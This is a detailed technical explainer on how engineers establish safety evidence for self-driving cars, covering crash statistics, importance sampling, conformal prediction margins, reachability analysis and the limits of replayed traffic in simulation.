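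However, engineers already have some confidence in each new version before they test it on public roads. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes research on how much driving adds to this confidence. Suppose engineers see a 90% chance that a new version causes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles and a 10% chance that a fault has raised the rate to 2. After 50 million miles without a death, the probability of the fault falls from 10% to about 4%. If they had started at 50%, the same miles would reduce it to 29%. The result depends heavily on their initial confidence, which has to come from something other than those miles.

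The traffic behind the statistics also differs from city to city. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 2.49 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco, but Waymo's cars have a higher rate in Los Angeles (0.86) than in San Francisco (0.67). Applying the 90% reduction from San Francisco to Los Angeles would have predicted about 0.25 injury crashes per million miles, less than a third of the actual rate. There is no record for snow, because none of the cities gets much of it, and the statistics exclude freeway miles because Waymo has too few of them.

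### Deaths are still too rare

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately and says it hasn't driven far enough for a significant result, though it may be close. The human drivers in the IIHS study were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo has had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths. We could conclude with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is lower than the human drivers' rate only if at most one of those three was fatal.

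The formula assumes that crashes are independent, but a single defect can cause several, which makes a large difference when the numbers are this small. Two Waymo cars collided with the same towed pickup because of the same fault. If both crashes had been serious, that fault would have added two to a total of three.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is limited evidence of safety, because removing a driver who ran a red light, for example, usually prevents the crash. The second depends on how well the simulation represents the remaining driver.

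### Testing dangerous situations more often

Most miles are uneventful, and crashes become harder to find as policies improve. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated everyday traffic and estimated one crash every 240 miles. At that rate, engineers soon have many crashes to study. Human drivers crash about once every 540,000 miles, according to the same paper, and a policy that good would complete most simulations without incident.

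In accelerated testing, engineers deliberately make dangerous situations more common and then correct for having done so. Let f(s) be the share of real encounters that are of type s, and q(s) the share in the tests. Each crash in a situation of type s then counts with the weight

w(s) = f(s)/q(s)

and the estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all crashes, divided by the number of test runs. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

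Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of every 10,000 real encounters, and the policy crashes in 5% of these cases and never in any other. Its true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or one crash per 200,000 encounters. Engineers who sample ordinary traffic need about 2 million runs to see ten crashes. If they instead make 2,000 runs, half of them with hard braking, they can expect 50 crashes. Weighting each crash by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0002/2,000 = 0.000005, which matches the true rate.

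The figure of 1 in 10,000 did not come from the tests. If drivers really brake hard in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, the same 50 crashes imply a crash rate ten times as high, and the 2,000 runs would not reveal the mistake. Engineers therefore need to know how often each dangerous situation occurs on real roads, and those frequencies are a partial model of traffic. They also need to know how often each version of a situation occurs, since braking at 6 m/s² and at 10 m/s² may end very differently. The calculation also leaves out any situation that nobody thought of.

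The 1,000 ordinary runs also make the estimate uncertain. Each has a weight of about 2, so a single crash among them would add 2/2,000 = 0.001 to the estimate, 200 times its previous value. Even if none of them crashes, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the policy crashes in less than 0.3% of ordinary encounters. A strict upper bound on the overall rate is therefore about 600 times the estimate. To lower that bound, engineers need many more ordinary runs or some other reason to believe that ordinary encounters are safe.

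### What regulators accept instead

Regulators mostly ask the manufacturer for a convincing argument and continued reporting after release, rather than a proof or 275 million miles of driving. The argument is usually a safety case, a structured document in which the developer describes how the system works, the tests, the required results and the actual results. In its safety case, Waymo aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", and it checks each new software version against its own criteria before release. Unlike the claims in a proof, "unreasonable risk" is not defined by a fixed set of situations or a violation probability, so somebody has to judge what is reasonable.

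On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must have audited systems for managing safety throughout the product's life, and must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. They must also monitor the cars in use, report on their performance and record safety data on board. Countries adopted the same rules under two agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the first, from 1958, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The US, China and Canada voted under the second, from 1998, which has no such mutual recognition.

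A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, but *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, gave a timeline of about a month, which is hard to reconcile with that date. China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

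NHTSA's reporting order is still the main federal source of evidence on crashes in the US. Since June 2025 its thresholds for minor damage have been closer to those for human drivers, which should make comparisons easier. But companies don't have to report their miles, so for most fleets nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

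Mileage alone would not satisfy the UN rules either. They require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, but the published crash comparisons use all drivers, including drunk ones, as the benchmark. Waymo does test its software in individual conflicts against a model of a sober, attentive driver. But no one knows how many miles such drivers cover, so there is no crash rate for them to compare with a fleet's.

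## How can recorded traffic bound what other road users will do?

Serious crashes are rare, but every mile of city driving includes people walking, braking and changing lanes, and a fleet can record them all. Comparing forecasts of their movements with the recordings shows how large the errors tend to be. A planner can use the size of these errors to keep enough distance.

### From past errors to a margin

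A neural network that forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds may be off by half a metre one time and three metres another, and nobody has a formula for the error. Conformal prediction uses the past errors of any such predictor to calculate a margin that will contain a new error with a chosen probability.

Engineers first train the predictor and leave it fixed. They then take N recorded cases that played no part in the training, known as the calibration set, and measure how far each forecast was from the pedestrian's real position. They choose α, the acceptable probability that a new error exceeds the margin, and sort the N errors from smallest to largest. The margin C is the error with rank

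p = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The next pedestrian's region is a circle of radius C around the forecast position.

With N = 99 and α = 0.1, p is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so C is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.4 m, the next pedestrian has at least a 90% chance of being within 1.4 m of the forecast.

The proof requires no knowledge of how pedestrians move. If the new case and the 99 old ones come independently from the same distribution, nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, so its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The error is no larger than C exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. In general, the probability is p/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α because p was rounded up. Ties between errors can only raise this probability.

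The argument works for any predictor. A poor one has larger errors and therefore a larger margin, but the margin still holds with the same probability. The argument fails if the new case comes from different traffic than the recordings.

Small values of α require a lot of data. The rank p can't be higher than N, so N must be at least 1/α − 1. For α = 0.0001, that means at least 9,999 recorded cases, and with exactly 9,999 the margin is the largest error among them. With 9,998 cases, the formula gives a rank of 9,999, which is higher than the number of recorded errors, so the only valid margin is infinite.

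A car in a city needs a small α. If it passes 200 pedestrians a day and α is 0.1, about 20 of them may leave their regions. Most of these departures would be harmless, since a pedestrian can also leave the region by walking away from the car, but the guarantee does not distinguish between directions.

### One score for the whole scene

A single position two seconds ahead isn't enough for planning. The car needs to know where everyone nearby could be throughout a manoeuvre.

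Suppose engineers calculate a separate margin with α = 0.05 for each of 20 time steps. If the errors at different steps were independent, all 20 margins would hold at once only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Errors along one path are closely related, so the real figure is probably much higher, but it can't be calculated from the rank argument. Without further assumptions, engineers can only say that the probability of at least one margin failing is no more than the sum of the 20 failure probabilities, which is 20 × 0.05 = 1 and so guarantees nothing. Separate margins for several pedestrians cause the same problem.

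The solution is to give each recorded scene a single score that covers every road user j and every time step τ:

R = max over j and τ of error(j, τ)/s(τ)

Here s(τ) is the typical error at step τ, which engineers measure on the training data. Dividing by it keeps the last steps, where forecasts are worst, from dominating the score. Engineers rank the scores as before to find C, and the margin at step τ is C × s(τ). With probability at least 1 − α, every road user in a new scene stays inside their region at every step.

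A case is now a whole scene, so 2,000 scenes, each with three pedestrians, count as 2,000 cases rather than 6,000. Pedestrians in the same scene respond to the same traffic light and to one another, so the errors in predicting them are not independent.

The guarantee also holds only on average over scenes. If one scene in 20 contains a running child, the regions could fail in every one of those scenes and still hold in 95% of all scenes.

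### An unlucky calibration set

The 90% in the example is a probability over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. But engineers have only one calibration set, and it may contain unusually easy cases. With N = 99 and α = 0.1, 46% of calibration sets produce a margin that covers fewer than 90% of new cases, and 6% produce one that covers fewer than 85%.

A stricter guarantee applies to the calibration set in hand. Let q be the distance that a share 1 − α − γ of all possible errors stay below. If the margin C is smaller than q, at least 1 − α of the recorded errors must lie below q, although only 1 − α − γ of all errors do. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample can differ from the population, puts the probability of such a sample at no more than e^(−2Nγ²). Setting this equal to β gives

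γ = √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

With confidence 1 − β, the violation probability ε for this particular margin is therefore at most α + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). (Many papers write δ instead of β.)

For N = 99 and 99% confidence, the correction is 0.15, so the guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to 75%. Reducing the correction to 0.01 takes about 23,000 cases. For very small α, the corrected guarantee is useless because the correction is much larger than α. With 9,999 cases and an intended α of 0.0001, the correction is 0.015, or 150 times α.

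The formula for k violations in sampled runs applies here with k = N − p, because each recorded error above the margin counts as one violation. It gives a tighter result, guaranteeing 82% coverage in the example instead of 75%. The next table shows the fewest cases needed when the margin is the largest recorded error.

| Allowed probability of leaving the region | Cases needed, averaged over calibration sets | Cases needed for the set in hand, 99% confidence |
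|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 46,050 |

### Margins as constraints for a planner

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built such margins into a planner. It uses model predictive control, which means that at every step it searches for the cheapest sequence of steering and acceleration commands that satisfies a set of constraints. For each pedestrian and each future step τ, one constraint is

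distance from the car's planned position to the forecast position ≥ safety distance + C(τ)

If the forecast is wrong by at most C(τ), the real pedestrian is at least the safety distance away. The car carries out only the first command, then observes the pedestrians again and makes a new plan.

Lindemann and colleagues score each step separately instead of the whole path at once, using the largest prediction error among the pedestrians. They allow each of the T steps a failure probability of α/T, so the probabilities add up to at most α. Because the car replans at every step, the proof only needs the margin for the next step to hold each time.

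The proof also requires that the planner find, at every step, a plan that satisfies the constraints, and that the pedestrians move as they would have without the car. Lindemann and colleagues consider the second condition approximately true for a car that drives cautiously.

They first tested the method on a small simulated robot among three pedestrians, whose paths came from a crowd simulator called ORCA. The predictor was a social LSTM, a neural network that accounts for how nearby people affect one another. They used 2,000 scenes to train it, 2,000 to calibrate the margins and 500 to test the method. Each scene lasted 20 steps of an eighth of a second, and α was 0.05, so the margin at each step was the fifth-largest of 2,000 errors.

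In 498 of the 500 test scenes (99.6%), all three pedestrians stayed within the regions calculated at the start. The guarantee was only 95%, which shows how cautious it is to divide α by the number of steps. Replanning lowered the average cost, which penalised speed, to 367, compared with 414 for following the first plan to the end.

The second test simulated a car and four pedestrians at a junction in CARLA. Lindemann and colleagues used 1,000 scenes for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. The car drove for 30 seconds, replanned twice a second and looked five seconds ahead. It violated the safety distance in one of the 100 test runs. That result bounds the violation rate at 4.7% with 95% confidence, which is just enough to support the 5% target.

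However, the theorem doesn't cover these runs, because Lindemann and colleagues made three practical changes. First, they divided α by 30 although each run had 60 steps, because they had too few calibration scenes. Each margin was then the second-largest of 1,500 errors, and adding up the probabilities of exceeding the margin over 60 steps gives 60 × 2/1,501 ≈ 8% instead of 5%. Second, the margin for a given number of steps ahead varied slightly during a run, and they always used the smallest value. Third, their equations for the car didn't quite match CARLA's, so they let the planner relax a constraint when it couldn't otherwise find a plan.

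The pedestrians in both tests were simulated, so the margins describe a predictor's errors on pedestrians from two simulators. Real pedestrians may well be harder to predict.

Larger margins also make it harder to find any plan. In CARLA, no plan for the full 30 seconds satisfied the constraints, because the regions grow as forecasts reach further ahead. In the extreme case, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem, the regions fill all the free space and the robot stops.

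### What this proves about a learned policy

The guarantee applies only to a planner that obeys the constraints. A learned policy that maps camera images directly to a trajectory has no such constraints, so it may plan a path through the middle of a pedestrian's region, and the theorem does not limit how often this happens. Most later work still builds the margins into the planner. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents two more planners of this kind.

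Engineers can also place a filter between the policy and the car, as in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (2023), where the controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. Any guarantee then applies to the policy and filter together, not to the policy alone.

If pedestrians ignore the car, engineers can test an existing policy more directly by replaying independent recorded scenes around it, counting the collisions and applying the bound from sampled runs. This requires neither a predictor nor a margin. However, they must reproduce what the policy would have seen once it leaves the recorded car's path, which is difficult with camera images. Conformal regions are useful mainly because they give a planner the areas where people might be while it can still avoid them.

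### Every model that fits the data

Conformal prediction always leaves some probability of failure. Other methods are designed to give certainty. They calculate every model of motion that is consistent with the recordings, then apply all of them to find everywhere a road user could go. In practice, samples alone can't give certainty, so these methods also assume a form for the equation of motion and a limit on the noise.

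Suppose a driver's speed as he approaches a junction follows

v(t+1) = a × v(t) + w(t)

with one second between steps. The constant a is unknown, and the noise w is never more than 0.5 m/s in either direction. In one recording, the speed falls from 10 to 9 m/s. With this much noise, a must be between 0.85 and 0.95. In a second recording, the speed falls from 20 to 17.4 m/s, so a must be between 0.845 and 0.895. Only values from 0.85 to 0.895 fit both.

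If the driver's speed is now 16 m/s, after one second it will be between 16 × 0.85 − 0.5 = 13.1 m/s and 16 × 0.895 + 0.5 ≈ 14.8 m/s. Applying the same range of a again gives 10.6 to 13.8 m/s after two seconds. These limits are certain if the equation and the noise bound are correct.

But a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² will be travelling at 8 m/s after one second, far below the lower limit. If the recordings had included a fall from 10 to 6 m/s, no value of a would have fitted all of them, and the engineers would have known something was wrong. Without such a recording, the calculation produces a narrow range that looks reliable even though it excludes this driver.

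With several state variables, a becomes a matrix, and the noise again leaves a whole set of possible matrices. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (2020) and its successor *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021) describe this set with a matrix zonotope, which consists of a central matrix plus a sum of other matrices, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. They calculate it as

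M = (X⁺ − W) × [X⁻; U⁻]†

X⁻ contains the recorded states, U⁻ the inputs such as steering or acceleration, and X⁺ the states one step later. W is the set of all noise sequences within the bound, and † denotes the pseudoinverse, which replaces the inverse when a matrix isn't square. The recordings must also be varied enough to separate the effect of each state and input. Recordings of a driver who always holds the same speed provide almost no information about how he drives at other speeds.

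To find the next reachable set, the tool multiplies every matrix in M by every state the road user could be in and adds the noise. The older methods usually can't represent the resulting shape, so they use a larger set that contains it, and the overestimate grows with each step.

*Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (Zhang, Niazi and colleagues, 2026) removes this source of error by using a richer family of shapes, including shapes with dents, that can represent the result of the multiplication exactly. The method can also narrow the set of models as new data arrive, by keeping only those that fit both the old and new recordings.

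Only the multiplication and similar operations are exact. The set M may still contain models that don't fit the data, and the noise bound may be larger than necessary. The exact shapes also become more complicated with every step, so Zhang and colleagues simplified them in their experiments, which made the sets slightly larger.

The method requires a known bound on the noise and a linear or polynomial equation. For a polynomial, engineers need to know which terms can occur, or at least the highest degree. The number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree. For four cars with four state variables each, a polynomial of degree three can have 969 terms, and the recordings must be varied enough to separate the effects of all of them.

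Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an artificial linear system with five state variables and a polynomial one with two, neither related to traffic. They had 140 data points for the polynomial system. With very little noise, the reachable sets closely matched those calculated from the true equations. With a thousand times as much noise, the sets were much looser until new data narrowed them. In the low-noise test, the calculation took 2 seconds, compared with 0.004 seconds for the 2021 method.

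### Does it work for people?

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies an older version of the method to real pedestrians, using recordings from a large junction in Tianjin, China. The state is the pedestrian's position and the input is their velocity.

With this choice, the equation of motion is largely known, since the next position is roughly the current one plus velocity times the length of the step. It is harder to know which velocities a person might choose, and Söderlund and colleagues assume that the recordings contain the full range.

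To keep the sets small, they sorted the recordings into types of behaviour, such as crossing to the left, crossing illegally or not crossing. For each new pedestrian, they used only recordings of the same type that started nearby, heading in a similar direction. For a pedestrian at one corner, the set for crossing to the right was about a fifth the size of the set calculated from all nearby recordings, and the set for crossing straight ahead was about a tenth the size.

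Their theorem guarantees that the calculated set always contains the pedestrian. But in about 100 seconds of test data, the smaller sets contained the pedestrian only about 91% of the time for forecasts more than three seconds ahead. The larger sets, calculated from all nearby recordings, contained the pedestrian about 98% of the time for forecasts more than six seconds ahead. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must therefore be false for these pedestrians.

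Söderlund and colleagues expect better sorting to improve the results considerably. But the larger sets didn't depend on the sorting, so their failures must have another cause, most likely that some test pedestrians moved in ways the earlier recordings didn't contain. The smaller sets may also do worse than 91% on the road, because the sorting rules use where the pedestrian goes next, which a car would have to predict.

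Conformal prediction could have used the same recordings to set margins for 98% coverage without assuming a linear equation or a noise bound. Like the larger sets, these margins would not have provided certainty.

It isn't clear whether anyone has applied this kind of set propagation to recordings of human drivers. The closest case is probably *Robust Nonlinear Data-Driven Predictive Control for Mixed Vehicle Platoons* (2025), which uses matrix zonotopes to control platoons of automated and human-driven cars. Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues (2017) used observed trajectories of human-driven cars in *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*, but they statistically estimated the most precise set of states that a car is likely to enter, rather than applying every model consistent with the data.

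Data-driven reachability analysis is difficult to apply to other drivers, partly because nobody outside the car can record their pedal and steering inputs directly. Engineers also can't choose those inputs on public roads, so they can't use the method in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (2026), which selects inputs that make the data more informative. A driver's behaviour may also change from one moment to the next. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) updates the set of models for systems that change over time, which may help if the change is gradual but probably won't help much if it is abrupt, such as when a distracted driver looks up from a phone and brakes.

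The noise bound is the biggest obstacle. For a machine, engineers can often derive it from the sensors and the physics. For a driver, "noise" includes every decision that the equation leaves out, and no specification gives a bound for those. Engineers can instead estimate the bound from the recordings, by looking for a model and a range of uncertainty whose reachable sets contain all the recorded behaviour. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) describes existing methods of this kind, some of which use scenario optimisation to limit the probability that new behaviour falls outside the sets. Engineers then don't need to know the bound in advance, but they can't be certain that the sets will contain all new behaviour.

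## What happens to a guarantee when traffic changes or reacts to the car?

A conformal margin loses its guarantee when the traffic differs from the recordings. This happens, for example, when a company records pedestrians in Phoenix and then drives in Boston, or records at noon and drives in the evening rush. Traffic can also react to the car, so the same people on the same street may behave differently once the company changes the driving policy.

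New recordings from Boston solve the problem of changed traffic. Traffic that reacts to the car is a harder problem, because nobody can record how people react to a new policy until it has driven among them.

### A pedestrian who stops halfway

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing the road at 1.4 m/s. The engineers' recordings come from a policy that slows down for everyone, so the pedestrians in them almost always kept walking. A predictor that assumes a constant walking speed was within 0.5 m of their actual position in 90% of cases, so the engineers set the margin at 0.5 m.

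A new policy uses this margin to save time by passing behind the pedestrian without slowing down, 1.5 m from his forecast position (a safety distance of 1 m plus the margin). The pedestrian sees the car coming at full speed and freezes one second before it passes. This leaves him 1.4 m short of the forecast position, and the car misses him by 0.1 m.

The recordings were accurate and the engineers applied the statistics correctly, but the margin described pedestrians in front of a car that slows down.

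Suppose the engineers now record encounters with the new policy and find that the margin has to be 1.5 m. The planner then stays 2.5 m away from the forecast position, and fewer pedestrians freeze. The car no longer drives the way it did when the 1.5 m was measured. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the plan and the margin depend on each other.

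### What replayed traffic misses

The new policy in the example would pass a log-replay test, in which the recorded road users can't react. The recorded pedestrian keeps walking, as he did for the cautious car, and the car with the new policy drives about 1.5 m behind him.

Replay can also make a safe policy look unsafe. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tested simulators on scenes in which the ego vehicle departs from the recording. Replay produced many collisions and all the learned simulators produced far fewer, so other drivers could have avoided many of the collisions in replay. Because replay errs in both directions, engineers can't correct its results with a fixed allowance.

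Some researchers choose replay deliberately. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but replay for testing, on the grounds that test results in reactive traffic would depend on the simulator's accuracy as well as the policy's quality. *DriveE2E* (2025) also replays real trajectories, for realism and reproducibility, and warns that reactive models may be unstable or unrealistic. These are good reasons to use replay for comparing policies. But replay is also a model of traffic, one in which nobody reacts to the car, so its results can be reproducible and still be wrong.

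How much it matters that replayed traffic cannot react to the car depends on the kind of failure. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compared driving models before and after a further stage of training. Reinforcement learning raised the open-loop score of one model, Qwen-Drive, by 0.016 to 0.083, but its closed-loop score fell by 0.32 to 0.44 with replayed traffic and by 0.30 to 0.42 with reactive traffic. Both closed-loop tests therefore exposed the problem. In one comparison with reactive traffic, collisions rose from 13 to 57 and exits from the drivable area from 28 to 118. Replay is good enough to catch a car leaving the road, since that usually happens whether or not anyone reacts. It is least reliable for failures that begin with another person's response.

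A related problem is that a good policy may score poorly on measures that compare it with a recorded drive, because it may drive differently from the recorded expert. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) therefore reports these measures separately from those that don't use the recording. When the planner had less time to compute, down to 30 ms per step, its compliance with safety and traffic rules stayed close to the expert's, but its results on the recording-based measures got worse. Combining all the measures into a single score would have made the car look less safe.

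One alternative is a reactive simulator. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-based cars in an existing benchmark with learned ones that respond to the ego vehicle. However, a simulator that imitates recordings well doesn't necessarily react well. In *ReactSim-Bench*, the simulator MTR matched the recordings less closely than CTG did but had fewer collisions once the ego vehicle departed from the recordings.

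### Margins for traffic that has changed

If engineers know how far new traffic can differ from the recordings, they can compensate by enlarging the margin, a method called robust conformal prediction.

Suppose first that the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between the old traffic and the new. Then

P_new(error ≤ C) ≥ P_old(error ≤ C) − ρ

With ρ = 4%, a margin that covers 94% of old cases covers at least 90% of new ones. With ρ = 10% or more, no finite margin can guarantee 90% coverage, because a tenth of the new cases may be arbitrarily bad.

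Suppose instead that every error may grow by up to w metres. More precisely, old cases can be paired with new ones so that the errors in each pair differ by at most w. The engineers then keep the same rank and add w to the margin. They can also combine the two corrections.

One fixed set of recordings has to allow for every kind of traffic the car might meet, so ρ and w can become too large for the planner to find any path. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reduce the difference by generating calibration data for the traffic at hand. Their method has four steps:

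1. The engineers choose a quantity that the car can observe and that affects how predictable others are, such as traffic density or visibility.
2. They train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data step by step, to generate prediction errors for any value of that quantity. Generating errors takes much less computation than generating whole trajectories.
3. On the road, the car measures the quantity, generates several hundred sets of errors and ranks them to find the margin C.
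4. It adds a further margin w for the difference between generated and real errors.

The planner then treats the enlarged margins as constraints, as in the earlier work by Lindemann and colleagues.

A simpler option is adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the margin as the car observes its own errors. Rahaman and colleagues object that it controls only the average error rate over time. A car could meet its target error rate over a year and still make most of its errors in its first week in a new city.

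### Two obstacles in a corridor

Rahaman and colleagues tested their method in ORCA, the crowd simulator that Lindemann and colleagues also used. The car drives along a two-lane corridor while one obstacle approaches in the car's lane and another moves along the other lane. Both obstacles keep to their lanes in the original data, but in the ten shifted environments they drift sideways towards the other lane, by 0.44 to 0.74 times the distance between the lanes.

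The observed quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. Traffic density, the paper's leading example, did not vary in the tests. The diffusion model was trained on every second environment, so four of the five environments left out of training lay between ones used in training.

The target was 90% coverage, meaning that all the obstacles stay within their regions throughout at least 90% of runs. The experiments compared four versions of the planner:

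| Calibration data | Extra margin | Result when the car follows its first plan to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings (Lindemann and colleagues) | none | frequent safety violations |
| Generated for the current traffic | none | some safety violations |
| Generated for the current traffic | estimated from a sample of the new traffic | almost no violations, coverage on target in all ten environments |
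| Generated for the current traffic | calculated from the diffusion model's training error | almost no violations, coverage on target in all ten environments |

The second row shows that generated data alone wasn't enough, even for the right sideways speed. Replanning at every step made collisions rarer, even where coverage was poor, because it let the car correct for a bad forecast. The single-plan comparison therefore makes the older method look worse than it would in normal use.

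The method is also slow. Planning takes about 42 ms per step without the generator. With 500 to 1,000 generated samples, it takes less than half a second, which Rahaman and colleagues consider fast enough given a limit of one second. But the simulation advances in steps of an eighth of a second, and a car at 20 m/s covers 10 m in half a second.

### Where does the extra margin come from?

The guarantee holds if w bounds the difference between generated and real errors. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know this difference without prior knowledge, and propose to estimate it.

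The calculated version in the last row of the table has a gap. Its formula bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the root-mean-square difference between paired errors, but adding w to the margin requires a bound on the largest difference, the ∞-Wasserstein distance. If the root-mean-square difference is 0.1 m, 1% of pairs could still differ by a full metre. A valid correction would be larger. In this example, at most 4% of pairs can differ by more than 0.5 m, so the engineers could add 0.5 m to the margin and raise the level from 90% to 94%. The smaller margin was sufficient in the ten environments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be elsewhere.

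Both ways of estimating w also use data from the new traffic, or from similar traffic if none is available. This removes much of the method's benefit when the car moves to a new city, because with 44 new scenes from that city, engineers can calculate a 90% margin directly, at 99% confidence, without a generator. The method makes more sense for changes within a single drive, such as rain or the end of a football match, when the car has no time to collect new scenes.

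The method also works only for changes that affect the observed quantity. For example, two cities may have equally dense traffic but very different customs about who goes first at a junction. The method does not cover reactions to the ego vehicle, which Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work.

### Changing the policy a little at a time

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle these reactions by limiting how much the policy changes at once. In each episode, the car follows the same plan many times while engineers record how far the pedestrian strays from a fixed forecast. The planner keeps the car away from that forecast by the safety distance plus a radius r. After each episode, the engineers use the recordings to choose r for the next episode.

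Let q be the conformal radius calculated from the latest episode. It is valid for the plan that the car has just followed. To transfer it to a new plan, the engineers need a limit S on how strongly people react: if no command in the new plan differs from the old one by more than d, no pedestrian's position changes by more than S × d at any moment. The prediction error can then grow by at most S × d, so the radius

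q + S × d

is valid for the new plan. For example, if S is 0.5 m per m/s and the car's speed changes by at most 0.4 m/s, the engineers add 0.2 m.

The difficulty is that d depends on the new plan, which depends on the new radius r′, which is what the engineers are trying to calculate. They therefore need a second limit, P, on how much the commands change per metre of radius. Then d is at most P × |r′ − r|. With κ = S × P, it is enough that

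r′ ≥ q + κ × |r′ − r|

If q is smaller than r, the radius can shrink, and |r′ − r| equals r − r′. Solving for the smallest r′ gives

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

If q is larger than r, the radius has to grow, and the solution is

r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ)

which works only if κ is less than 1.

Suppose the car has used a radius of 2 m, the recordings show that 0.8 m would have been enough, and κ is 0.5. The new radius is (0.8 + 1)/1.5 = 1.2 m. The car can't go straight to 0.8 m, because the plan for that radius would differ more from the old one and might provoke a stronger reaction. If the old radius was instead too small, with r = 0.8 m and q = 1.2 m, the new radius is 1.6 m. With κ = 0.9 it would be 4.8 m, so when traffic reacts strongly, even a small shortfall requires a much larger radius.

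Engineers can also avoid the limit P by trying different radii in the planner and comparing each new plan with the old one. This takes more computation, but in the pedestrian study below it led to the same final radius.

According to Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, an earlier iterative method guaranteed safety only once the radius had settled, and the radius might never settle. Their rule gives a guarantee for every episode.

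### A pedestrian and five quadcopters

In the first study, a simulated car has five seconds to reach a goal while a pedestrian walks past. The car pushes the pedestrian away, at up to 1 m/s when the two are very close and 0.5 m/s when they are 1 m apart. The forecast omits this effect by design. Each episode consists of 1,000 runs, and the target is 90% coverage with 95% confidence.

With the extra term, the radius shrank from its large initial value and settled near 0.78 m. Coverage stayed on target, and the car reached its goal at lower cost. Without the term, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered only when the radius stopped changing. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 m, and coverage again fell to nearly zero.

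Coverage fell so far because the first plan keeps the car well away from the pedestrian and hardly pushes them, so the recordings give a small radius. The next plan brings the car much closer and pushes harder. Random noise moves this pedestrian only about 0.1 m in each direction over five seconds, so nearly all runs have almost the same error, and a slightly stronger push moves nearly all of them out of the region at once. Real pedestrians vary more, so coverage would probably fall less abruptly.

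Leaving the region was also less dangerous here than it might be on a road, because this pedestrian always moves directly away from the car and never freezes in front of it.

In the second study, one quadcopter flew among five others, which used learned policies. Each episode had 200 runs for calibration and 100 for testing. The radius fell from 8 m to 3.8 m after one episode and to about 1 m after five. The quadcopter made better progress towards its goal, and coverage stayed above 90%.

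However, no collisions occurred under any of the four rules tested, including those without the extra term. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had trained together to avoid collisions, so they reacted little to changes in the plan. The study shows that the rule can reduce an overly cautious radius, but it provides no evidence that the extra term prevents collisions.

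The proof is also weaker for five neighbours than for one. The researchers calculated a 90% radius for each neighbour and used the largest, so that safety would hold for all five at once. But five separate 90% margins guarantee only a 50% chance that all five hold together. A single score for the whole scene would have avoided this weaker guarantee.

The 95% confidence also applies to each episode separately. Over 20 episodes, the 5% chances of an unlucky calibration set can add up to as much as 100%. Reducing the chance to 0.25% per episode keeps the total to at most 5%, and with 1,000 runs this only raises the correction to α from 0.039 to 0.055.

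### Do the assumptions hold on a road?

The limit S is the most demanding assumption. In the proof, S is calculated from how strongly each person's next position depends on the car and on their own current position, and it grows exponentially with the number of time steps. If the simulated pedestrian and the car always stay at least 0.8 m apart, the formula gives an S of about 190 m per m/s. Changing the car's speed by 0.1 m/s would then require 19 m of extra radius, although the car can't push this pedestrian more than 5 m in the whole run.

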